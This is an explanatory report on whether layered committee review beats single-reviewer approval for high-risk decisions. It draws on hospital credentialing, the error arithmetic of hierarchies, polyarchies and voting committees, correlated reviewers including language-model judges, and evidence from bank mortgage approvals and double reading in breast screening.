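# Multi-stage committee review versus single-reviewer approval for high-risk decisions

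## The two ways of approving a high-risk case

Hospitals, regulators and companies often have to decide whether to approve something that will hurt people if they judge it wrongly. In single-reviewer approval, one qualified person reviews the case and can approve it alone. In layered review, a recommender assembles the file and proposes a decision, a committee deliberates and records its view, and a final decision-maker (a person or a board) puts the decision into effect. Layered review takes longer and uses more expert time. Whether it catches enough extra bad cases to justify this depends on the cases and on how people run each stage.

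American hospitals use both methods, sometimes on the same doctor within a few months, so they make a good starting point.

### The long route: a surgeon applies to a hospital

A state license allows a surgeon to practice medicine but does not establish that she is competent to perform a particular operation in a particular hospital, as Olszyk explains in *Hospital Credentialing for the CMO* (2024). So hospitals check her qualifications and history themselves, which they call credentialing, and then grant her privileges, meaning permission to perform named procedures there. In the early days of credentialing, a license and a letter of introduction usually sufficed. Olszyk, a hospital chief medical officer, attributes much of the later rigor to lawsuits. In a 1965 case, an 18-year-old football player lost a leg below the knee after a doctor put it in a cast that was too tight. The ruling established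 that a hospital could itself be liable for the negligence of the people working in it.

Federal rules now require hospitals in the Medicare program to use at least two stages when appointing doctors to their medical staff. Under the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Condition of participation* (2015), the governing body appoints doctors after considering the recommendations of existing staff members. The 2026 edition of the Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk*, which matches the federal rules to the standards of that private accrediting body, contains the same wording. Hospitals decide what steps, if any, come between the recommendation and the appointment.

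PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center's *Medical Staff Credentials Policy* (2018, last revised March 2026) shows how this works at one Washington State hospital. The surgeon's application goes first to administrative staff, who check that it is complete and that she meets the threshold criteria. She must have an unrestricted license and recent clinical work. She must never have had her license suspended or revoked by any state, lost hospital privileges over competence or conduct, or resigned from a medical staff during an investigation. If she fails any of these criteria, the application stops unless the board grants a waiver. The staff also gather references, for instance from her former department chairs and the director of her residency. She is responsible for producing the evidence and resolving any doubts about it.

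The complete file then goes to the chair of the department she wants to join. The chair uses a standard form to report whether she meets the qualifications for appointment and for the privileges she has requested. The chair must also be available to answer questions from everyone who reviews the file later.

The credentials committee then considers the chair's report and sends on written findings and a recommendation. Its members can bring in an outside consultant or require a medical examination. They can also recommend approval with conditions, such as having another doctor proctor her (observe her work) or appointing her for less than the usual two years so that the hospital can watch her more closely.

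The medical executive committee, which leads the medical staff, considers those findings at its next regular meeting. It can adopt them, send the matter back with specific questions, or disagree. If it disagrees, it must state its reasons and supply supporting information. It does not have to do this when it agrees, so the record may not show whether the committee read the file closely or barely looked at it.

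A favorable recommendation goes to the board, which may appoint the surgeon, ask for more research from inside or outside the hospital, or reject or modify the recommendation. Board members are supposed to talk to the chairs of both committees before rejecting a favorable recommendation. The appointment procedure does not require the board to give written reasons for approving or rejecting her. If the board still rejects her, she can request a hearing. She can also request one if the executive committee recommends against her on serious grounds, and her application then waits until she has used or waived her hearing and appeal. The procedure does not let anyone request a hearing to argue that the hospital approved a surgeon too easily.

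All this should take up to 90 business days once the file is complete, though the hospital treats that as a guideline. These stages are fairly standard. Springfield Memorial Hospital's *Credentials Policy* (2025) has the same ones in nearly the same words, with a guideline of 120 days. So does the policy of HSHS, a Catholic hospital group, which also requires the credentials committee's chair to write to the applicant and explain why if the committee takes more than 60 days.

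### The short route: temporary privileges

The same surgeon may begin operating well before the board meets. Under the Joint Commission's (2025) standards for 2026, a hospital's chief executive or a designee can grant temporary privileges on the recommendation of the president of the medical staff or a designee. Two people must sign, but only the first makes the decision. For new applicants, temporary privileges last at most 120 days.

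PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center has three versions of the short route:

| Situation | Who grants the privileges | What has to come first | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant waiting for the executive committee and board | Chief administrative officer or chief medical officer | Full verification, a clean disciplinary record, favorable references, and favorable recommendations from the chief of staff and from the credentials committee or its chair | 120 days |
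| Important patient care need | Chief administrative officer or chief medical officer | A clean record, a current license, good standing at one hospital in the past year, the department chair's evaluation and the chief of staff's favorable recommendation | 120 days, with extensions in exceptional situations |
| Disaster | Chief administrative officer, chief medical officer or chief of staff | Proof of identity and license; staff confirm the license with its issuer later, normally within 72 hours | None set |

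Only the disaster version is strictly single-reviewer approval. In the other two, several people review the surgeon before one officer makes the decision, but no committee has to meet, because the chair of the credentials committee can act for its members. These two are about as close as everyday hospital practice comes to single-reviewer approval.

The table might suggest that the short route is mostly a convenience for applicants with spotless files. According to the Joint Commission's *Credentialing and Privileging* guidance, the more common reason is an important patient care need: a patient requires a skill that nobody on the staff has, a doctor is away and someone must cover, or there are too many patients for the doctors available. The hospital must document the need when it grants the privileges. Slow paperwork does not count by itself. If a hospital has three anesthesiologists and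 one has to stop work because a renewal is late, the resulting backlog of surgery would justify temporary privileges. A pediatrician with ten colleagues who can admit the children probably would not qualify. (The guidance dates from 2022 and addresses small rural hospitals. In the webinar *Accreditation 360* (2025), the Joint Commission told hospitals that it had renumbered the medical staff standards for 2026 and left its expectations unchanged.)

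Hospitals tend to use the quick procedure when they badly want to approve someone. Olszyk warns them against this pressure. At Springfield Memorial Hospital, the chief executive can grant visiting privileges in a life-threatening emergency and have the checks done immediately afterward.

Temporary privileges receive lighter scrutiny, but they are easier to undo. They expire automatically. At PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center, the officer who granted them can withdraw them at any time after consulting one of the medical leaders, and the hospital can require special supervision. Focused monitoring of the surgeon's work also starts the day temporary privileges are granted. In the Joint Commission's example, a doctor who receives them on July 1 is monitored from that day, even if the board does not meet until September 15.

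### What can go wrong

Suppose the surgeon is either safe and competent to do the operations she has asked for or not, and the hospital cannot be sure which. If the hospital lets her operate when she is unsafe, it makes a false approval, which harms patients. If it turns her away when she is safe, it makes a false rejection, which harms her and the patients who then wait longer or travel further for the operation.

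Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe surgeons that a review flags. A review with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags eight out of every ten. The number of false approvals also depends on the base rate, the share of unsafe surgeons among everyone who applies. With 1,000 applicants and a base rate of 5 percent, 50 are unsafe, so the review flags 40 and approves 10. With a base rate of 1 percent, the same review approves only two unsafe surgeons, although its sensitivity is still 80 percent.

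High sensitivity is also easy to achieve if nobody counts the false rejections, because a hospital that rejects everyone has a sensitivity of 100 percent. If the same review wrongly rejects 4 percent of the 950 competent applicants in the first example, the hospital loses 38 good surgeons while catching 40 bad ones, which may or may not be worthwhile.

Nobody knows the base rate precisely. *A case for revisiting peer review* describes the size of the problem as understudied and uncertain. It cites a 1990 Institute of Medicine report, which estimated that at any time 5 to 10 percent of US physicians are incompetent, impaired or otherwise routinely performing below standard. That estimate covers all physicians, and applicants to a given hospital could be better, since the threshold criteria screen some people out, or worse, if doctors who have run into trouble change hospitals more often.

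An escalation rule determines which cases, or which disagreements, go on to a further stage. Springfield Memorial Hospital has a clear one. If both committees favor the surgeon, the board can leave the decision to as few as two of its members, provided her file shows none of the following:

- a current or previously successful challenge to a license or registration
- an involuntary loss, denial or restriction of appointment or privileges elsewhere
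- an unusual pattern, or an excessive number, of malpractice judgments against her

Any one of these rules out the faster two-member review. The Joint Commission's list of warning signs is almost identical, but each sign only "usually" rules out the expedited process, and the hospital weighs it case by case. Every item on both lists is something another institution has already noticed and acted on. If no licensing board, hospital or court has ever dealt with a surgeon's poor results, they raise no flag and her file goes through the faster review.

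### Why the two routes are hard to compare

Hospitals do not send the same cases down both routes, so comparing the harm done by surgeons approved through each would not reliably show which route is safer. PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center, for example, reserves temporary privileges for applicants with clean files and sends doubtful cases through the committees.

Comparing the two routes by outcomes alone can be badly misleading, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an officer handles 1,000 clean files, 10 of them from unsafe surgeons, and catches 5. The committees handle 1,000 difficult files, 100 of them from unsafe surgeons, and catch 90. The committees are far better at detecting unsafe surgeons, with a sensitivity of 90 percent compared with the officer's 50 percent. But if neither route rejects a competent surgeon, about 1.1 percent of the surgeons the committees approve are unsafe,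 compared with 0.5 percent of those the officer approves, so the officer looks about twice as good on outcomes. Many new applicants also get temporary privileges first and full approval later, so a botched operation the following year counts against both routes.

A hospital cannot find out whether rejecting a surgeon was a mistake, because she never operates there. She may do well somewhere else, but with different patients and colleagues. Some unsuccessful applicants are not recorded as rejections. At PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center, an applicant who misses a threshold criterion is classed as ineligible rather than denied, and the hospital does not have to report it to the state board or to the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal database of adverse actions against clinicians. An application is also treated as withdrawn if the surgeon does not supply further information within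 30 days of a request. The count of approvals and denials therefore doesn't show whether the committee's questions deterred an unsafe surgeon or a good one took another job.

Doctors already on a hospital's staff can also escape scrutiny. The National Law Review's *When Resignation Equals Surrender* recounts that physicians used to resign and move to another institution with no record of the concerns about them, so Congress required hospitals to report physicians who surrender privileges while under investigation.

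False approvals should be easier to count because those surgeons do operate, but the harm can take many years to surface. The National Law Review's *Health Care Quality Improvement Act Immunity* describes a 2025 Montana Supreme Court case about an oncologist who gave a patient chemotherapy for more than a decade without a confirmed cancer diagnosis. The patient died of drug toxicity. The hospital employed no other oncologist who could judge the work, and outside reviewers had to document the pattern. A check on the doctor after two or three years would probably have recorded the approval as sound.

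A written policy also doesn't show exactly what a hospital does. The policy at Springfield Memorial Hospital requires only "substantial compliance" with its provisions, and minor departures from the procedure do not invalidate a decision. It lets a committee, through its chair, delegate its work to a single qualified person. A study that compares committee review with one signature may therefore be comparing one signature with a committee that skipped some steps.

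Direct evidence from credentialing is scarce. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) supports credentialing for robotic surgery based on expert consensus, but states that no data link the process to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. Better evidence has to come from settings where the same cases go through two kinds of review and someone can later establish the right answer.

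Companies that build advanced AI models face a version of the surgeon problem when they decide whether to release a model to the public, to selected users or inside the company. The company must choose whether the same person should assemble the test results, judge whether the model is safe enough and make the final decision. It will also struggle to learn from its past decisions, because nobody finds out what a withheld model would have done and the harm from a released one may take time to appear.

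## When a second stage is worth adding: the arithmetic of errors

Hospital outcomes may not show which route is safer, but if we know how often individual reviewers err, we can calculate the expected effect of adding another. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the method in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which studied how an organization's errors depend on the arrangement of the fallible people who accept or reject its projects. They were comparing markets, where an idea that one firm rejects can go to another, with bureaucracies, where a single refusal may end it, but the same calculation applies to surgeons.

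### Reviewers in series, in parallel and on a committee

Let p be the probability that a reviewer approves a case. p is higher for good cases than for bad ones, and the formulas below apply to both.

In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, each reviewer sees only the cases that the previous one approved, and a case needs every reviewer's approval to pass. If each of n reviewers independently approves a given case with probability p, the case passes with probability pⁿ. In a polyarchy, any reviewer can approve a case alone, and a rejected case goes to the next reviewer. The case then passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because it fails only if every reviewer rejects it.

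Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which all n members review every case and at least k of them must vote in favor. The probability of approval is then

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Setting k = n gives the formula for a hierarchy, and setting k = 1 gives the one for a polyarchy.

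In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, 50 are unsafe. Suppose each reviewer approves 90 percent of the safe surgeons and 30 percent of the unsafe ones. These numbers are invented, and the results are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| Rule | False approvals | False rejections | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15 | 95 | 1,000 |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 25.5 | 9.5 | 1,130 |
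| Two in series (hierarchy) | 4.5 | 180.5 | 1,870 |
| Majority of three | 10.8 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Unanimity of three | 1.35 | 257.45 | 3,000, or 2,644 in series |

A second reviewer in series stops 70 percent of the unsafe surgeons the first one missed, but also rejects 10 percent of the safe surgeons the first one approved. This nearly doubles the false rejections, and there are many more safe surgeons than unsafe ones. The polyarchy has the opposite effect. If reviewers have the same error rates in both structures, and those rates are above 0 and below 100 percent, a hierarchy approves fewer safe cases and fewer unsafe cases than a polyarchy.

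A hospital may run a hierarchy internally and still be part of a polyarchy, since a surgeon it rejects can apply elsewhere. Two reviewers in series approve an unsafe surgeon 9 percent of the time. If she applies to four such hospitals and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves her is 31 percent, slightly worse than with one reviewer at one hospital. Hospitals can reduce this risk if later ones learn of earlier rejections.

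### The break-even

Compared with one reviewer, two in series prevent 10.5 false approvals and cause 85.5 extra false rejections. So the second stage pays if a false approval costs more than 85.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 8 times as much as a false rejection. In general, if reviewers approve a share g of good cases and a share b of bad ones, the break-even ratio is

(number of good cases × g(1 − g)) ÷ (number of bad cases × b(1 − b)).

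The ratio depends heavily on the base rate. It rises to about 42 if only 1 percent of applicants are unsafe and falls to 1.7 if 20 percent are. This supports escalation rules that send doubtful files to a further stage and approve the rest without one, provided that the warning signs identify a riskier group.

Each additional stage is harder to justify than the last. A third reviewer in series prevents only 3.15 more false approvals and causes about 77 more false rejections, so the break-even ratio for that stage is 24. The break-even ratio triples with every stage because reviewers are three times as likely to approve a safe surgeon as an unsafe one, which triples the ratio of safe to unsafe surgeons who reach the next stage.

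This calculation leaves out the cost of the reviews, which is central to the 1988 paper. The second reviewer has to read the 870 files that the first approved. If each reading costs a tenth as much as a false rejection, the break-even ratio for the second stage doubles to about 16. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best hierarchy has fewer levels when reviews are expensive or the pool of cases is better.

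Reviewing in series also causes delay, because reviewers have to wait for each other, whereas committee members can review a case at the same time. Stiglitz (1989) adds in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design* that a breakdown at any one point in a hierarchy can hold up the whole hierarchy.

How much worse a false approval is than a false rejection depends on the hospital. For a large city hospital with plenty of applicants, it could easily be more than 8 or 16 times as bad, because the hospital can hire another good surgeon in place of one it wrongly rejected. A rural hospital with no other surgeon might reasonably put the ratio much lower, since a false rejection would leave its patients to go without operations or travel a long way for them.

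### Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

A majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, so no break-even ratio is needed to justify it. However, it requires 3,000 reviews for the 1,000 surgeons instead of 1,000. The hospital can reduce that to 2,192 by having two people review every file and asking a third only when they disagree, which happens for 192 surgeons. The decisions are the same as if all three had voted every time.

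One reviewer is therefore a rather weak benchmark for judging a second serial stage. Compared with a majority of three, two reviewers in series prevent 6.3 more false approvals but cause about 154 more false rejections, which is worthwhile only if a false approval is more than 24 times as harmful as a false rejection. Above that ratio, requiring all three reviewers to approve is better still. Two in series is therefore never the best option for a hospital that has three reviewers available and cares only about errors.

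The general condition for the best threshold comes from Sah and Stiglitz. Write q for g ÷ b, r for (1 − g) ÷ (1 − b), and β for the cost of approving all the bad cases divided by the cost of rejecting all the good ones. Then k votes out of n is the best rule when

rⁿ⁻ᵏ qᵏ ≥ β ≥ rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ qᵏ⁻¹.

In the example, q is 3, r is 1/7, and β is the cost ratio divided by 19, because there are 19 safe surgeons for every unsafe one. A panel of three should decide by majority if a false approval costs between about 1.2 and 24 times as much as a false rejection, and should require unanimity if it costs between about 24 and 513 times as much. Above that, the hospital would do best to reject everyone. In later work, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually suboptimal. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), intermediate structures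 can reach trade-offs between the two errors that neither pure form can, but they require consulting more people.

The good results for majority voting illustrate a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. If voters choose between two options, err independently, and each have the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent. In the example, a majority of five makes about 8 errors of each kind, and a majority of eleven makes about 4 false approvals and almost no false rejections.

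Both assumptions can fail in ways that matter for risky decisions. The competence assumption can fail because a reviewer who is right about most surgeons may still be wrong about most of the unsafe ones. If each reviewer approves 60 percent of unsafe surgeons, a majority vote of three approves about 65 percent of them, and larger committees approve even more. Two reviewers in series, who must both approve, let through 36 percent. So when bad cases look convincing, a majority vote is more likely to approve them than a single reviewer is, while requiring everyone's approval still gives some protection.

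Independence is even less safe to assume, since a hospital's reviewers, for example, all read the same file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops people from influencing each other's votes but does not make their errors independent, because they have usually seen the same evidence and learned the same methods.

Suppose that 10 of the 50 unsafe surgeons have spotless files because no institution ever acted on their poor results, so every reviewer approves them. Each reviewer also approves 12.5 percent of the other 40, which is 5 surgeons, and so still makes 15 false approvals. But two reviewers in series now make 10.6 false approvals instead of 4.5, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the total below 10. If the reviewers' errors on safe surgeons are still independent, the break-even ratio for the second stage rises from 8 to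 nearly 20. Watching these surgeons operate would help far more than having another person read their files.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that reviewers are competent and that their votes are independent, and here the two assumptions don't hold together. If the spotless files are treated as a separate group, the votes within it are independent, but the reviewers are always wrong about the unsafe surgeons. Averaged over all the unsafe surgeons, the reviewers are competent, but their votes are no longer independent. The *Jury Theorems* entry describes this as a fundamental tension and argues that the two assumptions are almost never justified together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a more modest theorem from more defensible assumptions, in which large groups remain fallible but still do better than small ones.

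### When reviewers copy each other

Reviewers can also lose their independence by deferring to whoever went first. Suppose the second reviewer in a series copies the first one's approval half the time and otherwise reviews the case properly. The probability that both approve an unsafe surgeon is then 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 19.5 percent, so false approvals rise from 4.5 to 9.75. In general, with a copying rate of c, the probability is p(c + (1 − c)p). *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organizations made up of people and AI agents, treats copying the same way, with separate rates for people and agents.

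Copying also reduces false rejections, from 180.5 to 137.75. In fact it halves everything the second stage does, good and bad, so the break-even ratio stays at 8 if reviews are free. They aren't, though, and the hospital pays for a full second stage while getting half of one. If each review costs a tenth of a false rejection, copying raises the break-even ratio from about 16 to 25. (This assumes that the copied reviews cost as much as the real ones, which is plausible if most of the cost lies in scheduling and paperwork, and less so if it lies in reading.)

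Copying weakens a majority vote more than it weakens a series of reviews. Imagine a committee of three in which the chair speaks first and each of the other two members copies the chair half the time. If either of them copies, the chair's view has two votes and wins. The committee truly decides by majority only when both members make up their own minds, which happens a quarter of the time. Overall, the committee makes 13.95 false approvals and 77.9 false rejections, not much better than the chair alone. How often real committee members copy has to be measured by experiment, and the report returns to this question when it discusses deliberation.

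Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, took the Sah and Stiglitz model and added a shared component to everyone's judgment, without any copying. They show that this weakens the protection that unanimity gives against bad cases. It also puts a floor under the error rate of a majority, however large the committee. If one reviewer is right with probability a, and ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' underlying judgments, the floor is

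Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, an infinitely large committee of the hospital's reviewers would make about 12 false approvals and 47 false rejections. Three independent reviewers would do better on both counts.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, at least for language models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, those from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Running the same model three times and taking the majority vote gave almost no improvement, because the runs nearly always made the same errors. There is no reason to expect the same correlation among surgeons' reviewers, who have had different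 careers.

Li and Hai also compared improvements to the voting rule on cases they had not used to fit their model. Setting the required number of votes according to the relative severity of the two errors, instead of defaulting to a majority, cut the average loss by about 13 percent. Accounting for correlations between reviewers' errors cut it by only about 3 percentage points more. An organization that knows little about these correlations can still gain a lot by deciding which error it considers worse and setting the required number of votes to match.

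### When reviewers relax

A reviewer who knows that someone else will check the case may be less strict. If two reviewers in series each approve a share b of bad cases, they let through b² of them. They match one careful reviewer, who approves 30 percent of unsafe surgeons, when b² = 0.3, or b is about 0.55. At that point the hospital is back to 15 false approvals, and if the reviewers relax any further, the second stage makes the hospital less safe.

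The effect on safe surgeons depends on why the reviewers relaxed. If they read the files with the same care but set a lower bar, they also approve more safe surgeons. Assuming their assessments follow a normal curve, each would approve about 97 percent, and the two stages together would wrongly reject about 51 safe surgeons, compared with 95 for the single careful reviewer. The second stage would still help, though not in the way the hospital intended. But if the reviewers skim the files and each still rejects 10 percent of the safe surgeons, the hospital gets 15 false approvals and 180.5 false rejections, and would be better off with the single careful reviewer.

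Lowering the bar can even be right. In the 1984 version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards. In one case, good and bad projects have equal stakes, and each reviewer sees a project's value with some random error. If fewer than half the projects are good, the reviewers in a polyarchy set the bar so high that no bad project can pass. The reviewers in a hierarchy never set it that high, because they would lose too many good projects at each stage. All these reviewers aim to maximize the organization's profit and know what the others are doing. Lowering the bar becomes dangerous when each reviewer overestimates how careful the others are.

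The 1988 paper mostly avoids this problem by holding each reviewer's error rates fixed. Sah and Stiglitz defend this assumption by showing that a committee member who approves at least half of good cases and at most half of bad ones has no reason to vote against her own assessment, whatever the others do. The reviewers in the example meet that condition. However, the proof only compares voting with one's assessment to voting against it, so it does not rule out a member who stops assessing cases and approves them all.

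### When an administrator settles the disagreements

The models so far use a fixed rule to turn votes into a decision, but in layered review the final decision-maker chooses what to do when the committees disagree. Perri (2014), in *Economics of Promotion & Tenure Committees*, shows that with this discretion, adding a committee can let in more bad candidates and reject fewer good ones, the reverse of the usual result.

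Perri, an economist, compares universities where only a candidate's department recommends tenure (a permanent post) with those where a college-wide committee also does. In the model, the administration always follows the department's recommendation when it is the only one, and always follows the two committees when they agree. If they disagree, it grants tenure with probability t. A weak candidate whom the department rejects has no chance of tenure under the first system, but could get it under the second if the college committee mistakenly supports her and the administration sides with the college.

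Suppose two reviewers read all 1,000 surgeons' files and an administrator approves a share t of the split cases. At t = 0 this is the same as two reviewers in series, and at t = 1 it is a polyarchy. The reversal happens at t = 0.5, where the hospital makes 15 false approvals and 95 false rejections, the same as with one reviewer, so the second review has reduced neither error. At t = 0.7, there are 19.2 false approvals and 60.8 false rejections. To make fewer false approvals than a single reviewer would, the administrator has to reject more than half of the split cases.

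The threshold is one half only when the two committees are equally accurate and unbiased. Perri thinks the department usually knows more about the candidate's field. If the department is right 90 percent of the time and the college committee 80 percent, adding the college committee increases false approvals once t exceeds about 0.31 but reduces false rejections only once t exceeds about 0.69. Between those values, the university makes more errors of both kinds with two committees than with the department alone. With t at one half, it is wrong about 15 percent of good candidates and 15 percent of bad ones, compared with 10 percent of each with the department alone. If the college committee is the more accurate one, there is a range of t in which adding it reduces both kinds of error.

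Favoritism strengthens the case for the second committee. Suppose the department supports 10 percent of candidates only because it likes them. With the same accuracies as before, the college committee then reduces false approvals as long as t is below about 0.48, instead of 0.31. Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone has the same goals, so their analysis leaves out favoritism. In the committee model in *Is Diversity (Un-)Biased?*, a wrong decision is always more likely when members want different things, though differences in how they interpret the evidence can improve decisions.

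Perri looked for evidence in the tenure procedures of universities with the top 75 American economics departments. Among the top seven, three had a committee outside the department, three did not, and at New York University the dean could choose between a committee and extra outside letters. Of the other 67 whose procedures Perri could find, only Duke had no such committee. Perri argues that universities equally worried about bad appointments could sensibly choose different structures if their administrators treat split recommendations differently. The pattern fits this argument, but habit could also produce it, and Perri had no data on how often administrators approved split cases.

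The reversal also depends on which committee the administration is willing to overrule. In one variant of the model, when the two committees disagree, the administration grants tenure only if the department was in favor. The college committee can then block candidates but cannot secure tenure for anyone the department rejected, so adding it cannot increase false approvals, whatever the value of t.

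## What direct comparisons with a single reviewer have found

At many banks, a loan officer needs a risk manager's approval to make a risky loan. This gives the risk manager the same kind of veto that the college committee has in Perri's last variant. In 2009 a large European bank changed which mortgages needed this second approval, allowing an unusually good comparison between one reviewer and two.

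The bank's second stage was one person, and most of the other evidence is also about a second person or an arbiter. Researchers have hardly ever tested a committee that deliberates and records its reasons.

### A second person with a veto

In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) analyzed 76,372 mortgage applications that a bank received between February 2008 and September 2011 from people buying a home to live in. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's software calculated a credit rating from 1 (best) to 12 and the size of the loan as a percentage of the property's value. If these were good enough, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. If not, the application went to a risk manager, unless the rating was so poor that the bank rejected the application automatically. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the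 documents, questioned the loan officer by phone or email, and usually decided within a day or two. They handled 8,512 applications, or 11 percent.

The risk managers saw the worse applications, just as the committees did in the invented hospital example, so a direct comparison of default rates makes the second approval look useless. Of the loans that had needed a risk manager's approval, 3.18 percent defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81 percent of the loans that loan officers approved alone. Berg dealt with the difference in applications in two ways.

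Berg's first method, called difference-in-differences, used a change in the rules on which loans needed a risk manager. Until April 2009, only loans for more than 100 percent of the property's value needed one. From May 2009, so did loans for 90 to 100 percent of the value to applicants rated 6, 7 or 8, and some smaller loans to those rated 8. Berg compared the change in defaults among the newly covered loans with the change among all the others.

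Among people who borrowed 90 to 100 percent with a rating of 5, whose loans still needed only a loan officer's approval, the default rate fell from 9.36 to 4.36 percent. Among those with a rating of 6, whose loans now needed a risk manager's approval, it fell from 14.15 to 2.54 percent. If the second group's rate had fallen only in proportion to the first's, it would have been about 6.6 percent. Across all the affected loans, Berg estimates that the new requirement cut the odds of default by 59 percent. This estimate assumes that nothing else in May 2009 helped the affected borrowers more than the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the extra fall was sudden, which fits a rule change better than a gradual economic recovery.

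The second method was a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold. Applicants rated 5 and 6 should be fairly similar, with the 6s somewhat riskier, but after the change the 6s defaulted less often. Berg estimates a 66 percent reduction in the odds of default, after adjusting for the trend across ratings. Loan officers may have changed the figures to keep some applications away from the risk managers, so Berg repeated the analysis with the figures they had originally entered. The estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

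The risk managers still accepted about 80 percent of the applications they saw. In a rough calculation, Berg assumes that about 5 percent of loans near the threshold would have defaulted without the risk managers' review, and that the review halved that rate. If they rejected one application in five to achieve this, about 15 percent of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. On these figures, out of 1,000 referred applications, they stopped 30 of the 50 bad loans, a sensitivity of 60 percent, and turned away 170 people who would have repaid, or between five and six for every default prevented.

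This was probably still worthwhile for the bank. A default rate of 15 percent over two years is about 7.5 percent a year, and the bank expected to lose roughly 30 percent of the loan when a borrower in this group defaulted. Lending to the rejected applicants would have cost about 2.3 percent a year, while the bank's margin was about 1 percent. However, this estimate depends on the rejection rate. Referred applications were a third less likely to end in a loan than the others. If the risk managers caused all of that difference, they turned away about nine good applicants for each default prevented, and the expected loss on the people they rejected was only about 1.5 percent a year.

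Berg credits the result to opposed incentives. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent. It paid risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them for excessive defaults, but expected them to accept a certain share of applications. Each side therefore looked for arguments the other had little reason to find. In one case, someone had entered an applicant's rental income twice, and the risk manager corrected the figure and rejected the loan. In another, a young couple on fixed-term contracts wanted to borrow 500,000 euros and had no money of their own to put in. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw excellent degrees and internships, and approved the loan.

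The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Berg tested whether risk managers were simply more experienced and whether loan officers went easy on existing customers. Neither alternative fit the data, since the second approval helped about as much even when the loan officer was experienced or the customer was new to the bank. But all the risk managers had the same incentives, so nobody knows how much a second loan officer, also paid by volume, would have helped, though I would guess much less.

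If loan officers were less careful knowing that someone else would check their work, the estimate at least includes that effect, because it compares the whole two-stage procedure with a loan officer deciding alone.

### Two readers and an arbiter

Errors are easier to count in breast screening, because two people read the same images and later tests reveal most of the cancers. In England, two trained readers use each woman's mammograms to decide whether to recall her for further tests. A false approval means sending home a woman with cancer, and a false rejection means recalling a healthy woman for unnecessary tests and worry.

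*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of screening for 805,206 women at 33 English centers in a trial called CO-OPS. The first reader wanted to recall 38,295 women, or 4.76 percent, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 49,857, or 6.19 percent. The centers sent cases to arbitration when the readers disagreed, and ultimately recalled 32,863 women, or 4.08 percent. They found 7,055 cancers, 627 of which only the second reader had spotted.

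Compared with the first reader alone, the full procedure found up to 10 percent more cancers and caused about a fifth fewer false alarms. The increase in cancers found could be smaller, because arbitrators may have dismissed some that the first reader had correctly flagged, and those would be missing from the total. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, also describe the single-reading comparison as hypothetical. The first readers knew that someone else would read the images too, and might have read them differently on their own.

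By the earlier arithmetic, having two people review every case and a third decide the disagreements should reduce both kinds of error. Once the second reader is in place, adding the third takes fairly little work. In Cooper and colleagues' larger sample from the same trial, the first two readers disagreed about only 3.4 percent of the 1,119,191 women.

The gain depends on the escalation rule, under which a concern from either reader is enough to trigger arbitration if the other disagrees. Cooper and colleagues' counts imply that the second reader alone flagged 873 of the 9,656 cancers in their sample, and the first reader alone flagged 313. Three other rules would have done worse:

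- If the second reader had checked only the women whom the first wanted to recall, the centers would have missed the 873 cancers.
- If they had recalled only women whom both readers flagged, they would have missed 1,186 cancers, or 12 percent.
- If they had recalled everyone whom either reader flagged, they would have kept these cancers, but in the 805,206-woman sample they would have recalled 52 percent more women than they did.

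For two-thirds of the women in the larger sample, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, which may have made the two agree more often.

Of the 46 centers in the trial, 13 had a third reader arbitrate and 33 used a group of two or more readers who had to reach a consensus. The overall results combine both kinds of arbitration, so they do not show whether a group decides better than a third reader alone.

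Studies elsewhere also found more cancers with a second reader, but not fewer recalls. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 Dutch screenings, a concern from either radiologist led to a recall. The second radiologist found 82 more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms. Recalls still rose slightly in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* and *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, although both included a way of settling disagreements.

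| Study | When the readers disagreed | Women recalled: one reader → full procedure | Cancers found per 1,000: one reader → full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* | A third reader or a group decided | 4.76% → 4.08% | 8.0 → 8.8 |
| *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* | The woman was recalled | 3.0% → 3.6% | 6.2 → 7.0 |
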